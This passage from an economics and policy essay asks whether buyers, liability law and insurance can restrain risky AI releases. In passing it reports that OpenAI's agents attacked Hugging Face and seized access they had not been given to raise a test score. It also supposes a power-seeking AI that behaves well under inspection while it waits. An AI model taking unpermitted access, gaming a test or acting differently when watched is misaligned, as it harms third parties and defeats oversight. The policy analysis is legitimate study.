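Employees and investors are counterparties too, and employees know more than customers do. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed the statement, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.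 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to act alone. They could have threatened to resign, the usual way employees discipline an employer, but they asked the government for help instead. They have unusual bargaining power, and some of them run the companies. If they doubt that a company can slow down alone, outsiders have reason to doubt that its customers will force it to.

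Signing also took little effort, and not everyone did it openly. When akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared for their jobs. The statement might also serve the companies' interests, since limits on everyone would protect those already in the lead. And the industry was divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival developers for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

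Amodei had made a similar point about money in a long essay of January 2026, which, according to Quartz, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". In September he published another, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that it proposed three measures: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company loses little by accepting evaluators that its rivals refuse, but it could lose its position by slowing down alone, and Amodei left slowing down to agreements with others.

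Investors have a stronger reason to object than the $50 billion example suggests, because many of them hold diversified portfolios. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 percent of the developer and $1.5 trillion of other assets. The release would earn it $500 million. If a catastrophe would destroy all its other assets, a 1 percent risk of one means an expected loss of $15 billion, 30 times as much. The fund should oppose the release even if it cares only about money.

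In practice a pension fund has little say over AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are private, and pension funds hold small stakes in them or none. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. A fund manager also cannot tell whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent or one in a million, and clients who compare her returns with a rival's every year won't credit her for helping to avoid one.

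### Thorstad's doubts

All of this matters only if power-seeking AI is a real danger. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it is. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he put the chance of the catastrophe it describes at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million.

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but he argues that a system might benefit from more money and computers without seeking them, or might seek them only in minor ways. He thinks Carlsmith gives too little argument that a system would go as far as disempowering humanity. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle this disagreement. OpenAI's agents did seize access they had not been given, but apparently only to raise a test score.

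Thorstad has also argued, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves at an explosive rate, partly because good ideas become harder to find. This weakens Carlsmith's argument less, since he says it does not depend on explosive improvement. Carlsmith has doubts too, noting that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go" and that most of the people he discusses it with share his concern.

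If Thorstad's number were the risk of a single release, the world's expected loss in the $50 billion example would be $80 million, and releasing the model would be the right decision. But his reasons for thinking the danger is tiny have nothing to do with buyers. Someone could accept them and still think buyers would be poor protection against a dangerous AI, so the claim that the market would stop one needs a separate defense.

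### What the economic models predict

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a partial defense of the market. Tsoy models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, so it has a reason to want a safer chatbot.

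The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety data grows, but each additional example helps less than the one before. If the provider's contribution is small, an agency adds data until the total reaches

K = (β × A × b / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

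Here b is how much accidents add to the cost of each sale before any extra training, A is how strongly higher costs reduce the agency's profit, β is how quickly data reduces accidents, and λ is the price of one example.

Suppose β is 1, A × b is $1 billion and an example costs $10. The agency pays for 10,000 examples, which cost $100,000 and leave it with $100,000 in expected accident losses. Now suppose accidents do ten times as much harm in total, and nine-tenths of it falls on people the agency does not have to compensate. The best number of examples would be about 31,600, but the agency still pays for 10,000 because b does not include other people's losses.

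Tsoy's main result is that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but the fee it negotiates gives it only part of the benefit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so they don't. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by shrinking the profits that pay for it.

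In the model, a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety or leaves it unchanged. A very strict standard may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Dividing the existing liability between the provider and the agencies changes only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to the agencies.

These results depend on favorable assumptions. The firms are alike, no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of business, and regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Most importantly, accidents cost the firms money, and the firms know how much safety data reduces them. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors. The model therefore fits Air Canada's chatbot much better than a power-seeking AI.

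*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, drops the assumption that firms can judge what they buy. In their account, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, but the cost of checking the result falls slowly because checking takes human time and expertise. Companies can produce far more than they can afford to check, so releasing unchecked work becomes the profitable choice for each of them, while part of the risk falls on everyone else. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality.

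The two models lead to different conclusions because they concern different products. A travel agency can count complaints about canceled bookings and spend accordingly, as Tsoy assumes, but it cannot tell how often an agent would have taken more access if given the chance. Catalini and his co-authors may be too pessimistic if AI systems become good at checking one another, although a company would then have to trust the checkers.

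The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious than either model and makes no prediction about what buyers will do. It does describe pressure on developers to put speed ahead of managing risk, and incentives to keep important information to themselves. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may impose ineffective rules if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof. Buyers face the same dilemma with less information, and most have to decide whether to renew a subscription before better evidence is available.

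## Can liability and insurance do what buyers do not?

BP and Volkswagen lost far more money in legal costs than in sales, and the polluters in the American share-price studies lost little beyond their legal costs. If AI companies also keep their customers after harming third parties, the strongest outside pressure on them is what a court could make them pay. That pressure works only if the company can pay and someone is left to hold it liable.

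### A bill larger than the company

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how a company behaves when it could owe more than it owns. The company weighs the cost of safety against the damages it expects to avoid, but it counts those damages only up to the value of its assets, because it can't lose more than that. It therefore spends too little on safety and takes on risky business that would lose money if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

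A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1/400 of the damages for a $400 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of damages gives it at most 1/400 of the right incentive to prevent one. Its safety spending can fall short by even more. Suppose its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and each $10 billion of safety work halves that chance. The first $10 billion would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $5 billion, so liability alone would not lead it to spend anything. The same $10 billion would reduce the total expected harm by $2 trillion, and safety work would be worth its cost up to about $80 billion.

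- The first $10 billion cuts the world's expected loss by $2 trillion.
- The same $10 billion cuts the developer's expected loss by only $5 billion, so the developer doesn't spend it.
- The world would gain from eight rounds of this work. They would cost $80 billion and reduce the chance to about one in 25,600.

Even the figure of 1/400 is too high. The catastrophe would destroy the developer anyway, so damages would add nothing to what it already stands to lose. If an AI system had taken power from humanity, there might be no court left to award damages.

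Damages can still deter disasters that the company and the courts would survive. Such disasters can be very large; BP's cost it $65 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in AI insurance, judged in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI might have to raise the money from investors. With the money it now reports having, OpenAI could probably pay too.

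Trout therefore doubts that a lack of money explains the biggest developers' carelessness. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to use a company's safety research without paying for it.

### Charging for near misses

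The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, when one of their systems causes some smaller harm.

Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in American law. The first is that victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. That is hard when even the developer may not know which precaution would have worked. Weil would apply strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already do this for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and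 keeping a pet tiger.

The second obstacle is that courts limit punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Weil wants them to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing the $400 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $40 billion. The same flaw will also cause about ten smaller incidents, each doing $5 million of damage. Ordinary damages would cost the developer a total of about $50 million. If courts added $4 billion to each award, the developer would expect to pay about $40 billion more, so it would fix the flaw even if that cost $10 billion.

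At a 1 percent risk, though, each award would have to be $400 billion, and the third award would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. The proposal therefore works best for risks that are small and come with plenty of warning.

It also needs a link between the incidents and the catastrophe. Weil accepts that developers might eliminate the incidents without much reducing the risk of catastrophe, so he would make the award depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces that risk. If a fix that prevents half of the incidents removes only a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, the $4 billion might shrink to $800 million. Judges and juries would have to estimate that relationship, which AI researchers dispute.

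A company facing such awards would also have less reason to report its own near misses. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, and it might have reported fewer if each could have cost it billions.

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that Weil's damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional, and a $4 billion punitive award on top of $5 million in actual damages would be 800 times. Trout also doubts that companies would clearly know what to fix if awards were based on a loose correlation. He proposes that the government insure the disasters that private insurers won't and charge developers a premium based on their risk.

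Such a premium would work like Pigou's tax. If it equaled the world's expected loss in the $50 billion release example, the developer would hold the model back at a 1 percent risk and release it at 0.01 percent. But someone has to estimate the probability, and a premium based on Thorstad's estimate would be 1/50,000 of one based on a 1 percent risk. Trout suggests prediction markets might help but admits they are far from ready.

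### When insurers reduce risk

By early 2026 Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). Insurance can influence a company that damages can't, because the company pays premiums every year, before any disaster, and can't escape them by going bankrupt afterwards. But a company has no reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay, so the law has to require insurance.

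Insurance can also make matters worse. A company that knows someone else will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting clients, charging careless ones more, making clients bear part of each loss or refusing to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

He finds that insurers have the least room to improve safety where a product hurts its own buyers, since buyers already press the seller to be careful. Insurers try hardest where a few large clients could each cause them huge losses. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern, with fewer accidents where it covers catastrophic risks such as oil spills or leaking storage tanks, and mixed or worse results where it covers small,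 frequent leaks.

The policyholders of a mutual insurer own it, so they keep whatever they save by having fewer accidents. A specialized insurer can afford to employ engineers who understand the business. An insurer with most of the market gains more from safety research than a smaller one. Insurers can also fund research jointly, as American car insurers did with an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

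Insurance fails to reduce risk in some of Trout's own cases. Some cyber insurers have helped clients reduce their legal exposure instead of their security problems, for instance by using lawyers to keep damaging findings out of court. He thinks clear and strict liability would make this less worthwhile. Insurers also do badly with harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, because the claims arrive too late to change anyone's behavior.

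An insurer that set premiums by past claims would charge too little to cover a power-seeking AI that behaved well while it waited for a better opportunity. The insurer would have to find the danger by inspection, as insurers of nuclear plants do.

### The nuclear precedent

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the early years because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance and capped the public's total claims after an accident at $560 million. The government promised $500 million of that, and insurers pooled their money to cover the other $60 million. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, still has a monopoly on this insurance.

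Congress later replaced the government's share with a second pool. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, operators across the country owe up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, payable over several years. Together, the two layers cap the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to act if that is not enough, but has not said who would pay.

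The second pool gives every operator a financial reason to worry about its neighbors' reactors, because it pays for their accidents as well as its own. The insurers also appear to judge the risk well. Their engineers inspect the plants and set surcharges, which Trout reports tend to agree with the regulator's findings. In 1981 researchers calculated from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government study had put it at once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth.

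The nuclear precedent is weaker on the size of losses covered. Trout notes that the insurers' maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including work on the plant itself, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. In a $400 trillion catastrophe, the American pools would cover one dollar in every 25,000 of losses. Engineers also know much more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how an AI system might seek power, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, might behave differently when it is being inspected.

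### What AI insurance covers

Trout reports that insurance brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copied text, because few of those policies mention AI. Where the wording is unclear, American courts tend to side with the policyholder. Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

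The German insurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a similar product through Lloyd's of London. These policies mainly protect customers and the companies that serve them, who already have reasons to complain about a bad product.

Existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

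He proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, with none of the usual exclusions. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent, because that would amount to insuring themselves. He expects commercial insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers set up a pool if the developers didn't.

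At a steep 10 percent of the cover, the premium would be $200 million a year, or 0.4 percent of a developer's $50 billion in revenue. A safety check that halved the premium would save $100 million, much less than the $417 million that delaying a new model by a month could cost the developer. A discount alone would therefore not persuade a developer to wait. An insurer's refusal to provide cover might, since a developer that needed insurance to operate would have to satisfy the insurer first.

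### The new laws and their fines

Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted on its own. LASST cites this rule against OpenAI. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Other laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models.

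| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 11 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

The American fines punish a developer for failing to plan or report, and victims can still sue for the harm itself. But the fines are far too small to make a company delay a valuable model. The European maximum of $1.5 billion is large, but only 3 percent of the $50 billion gain in the release example.

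The EU has also made it easier for victims to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a defect caused the harm if the technology makes this too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue under the directive.

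### The case against relying on liability

Heavy liability can drive useful products off the market. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how, by the 1980s, doctors, day-care centers, towns, and makers of vaccines and airplanes struggled to buy insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award. In 1986, Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines, regardless of who was at fault, and is paid for by a tax on each dose.

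Liability can lead companies to produce too little of a useful product even when courts make no mistakes. A vaccine protects neighbors who never paid for it, so a maker that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will make too little. An AI system that helped to discover cheap medicines would create the same problem. Catalini and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that without liability for rare disasters, reckless companies will outcompete careful ones. Both dangers are real, and courts would have trouble setting damages at a level that avoids both.

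Lawsuits also depend on proof. Drivers poisoned the air with leaded gasoline for decades, and no court ordered the lead companies to compensate the public. Trout accepts that insurance has the same weakness, since an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over. AI companies' logs may make harm easier to trace than it was with lead, but the companies hold the logs. Most cases also end in dismissal or settlement, as Ball points out, so courts rarely establish what happened or set a precedent.

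Some legal scholars therefore want liability mainly to fill gaps until governments write proper rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people and doesn't require a regulator to know in advance which precautions work. But rules that apply before release have an advantage for disasters that no company could pay for, because they don't depend on collecting money afterwards.

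Liability can still encourage safer AI if developers pass the cost on to their customers, as many would. If careless developers pay higher insurance premiums than careful ones and raise their prices to match, customers have a reason to choose the safer model. But if insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charge both the same premium, customers won't have that reason. AI will cost more and people will use less of it, but they won't be pushed toward the safer model.
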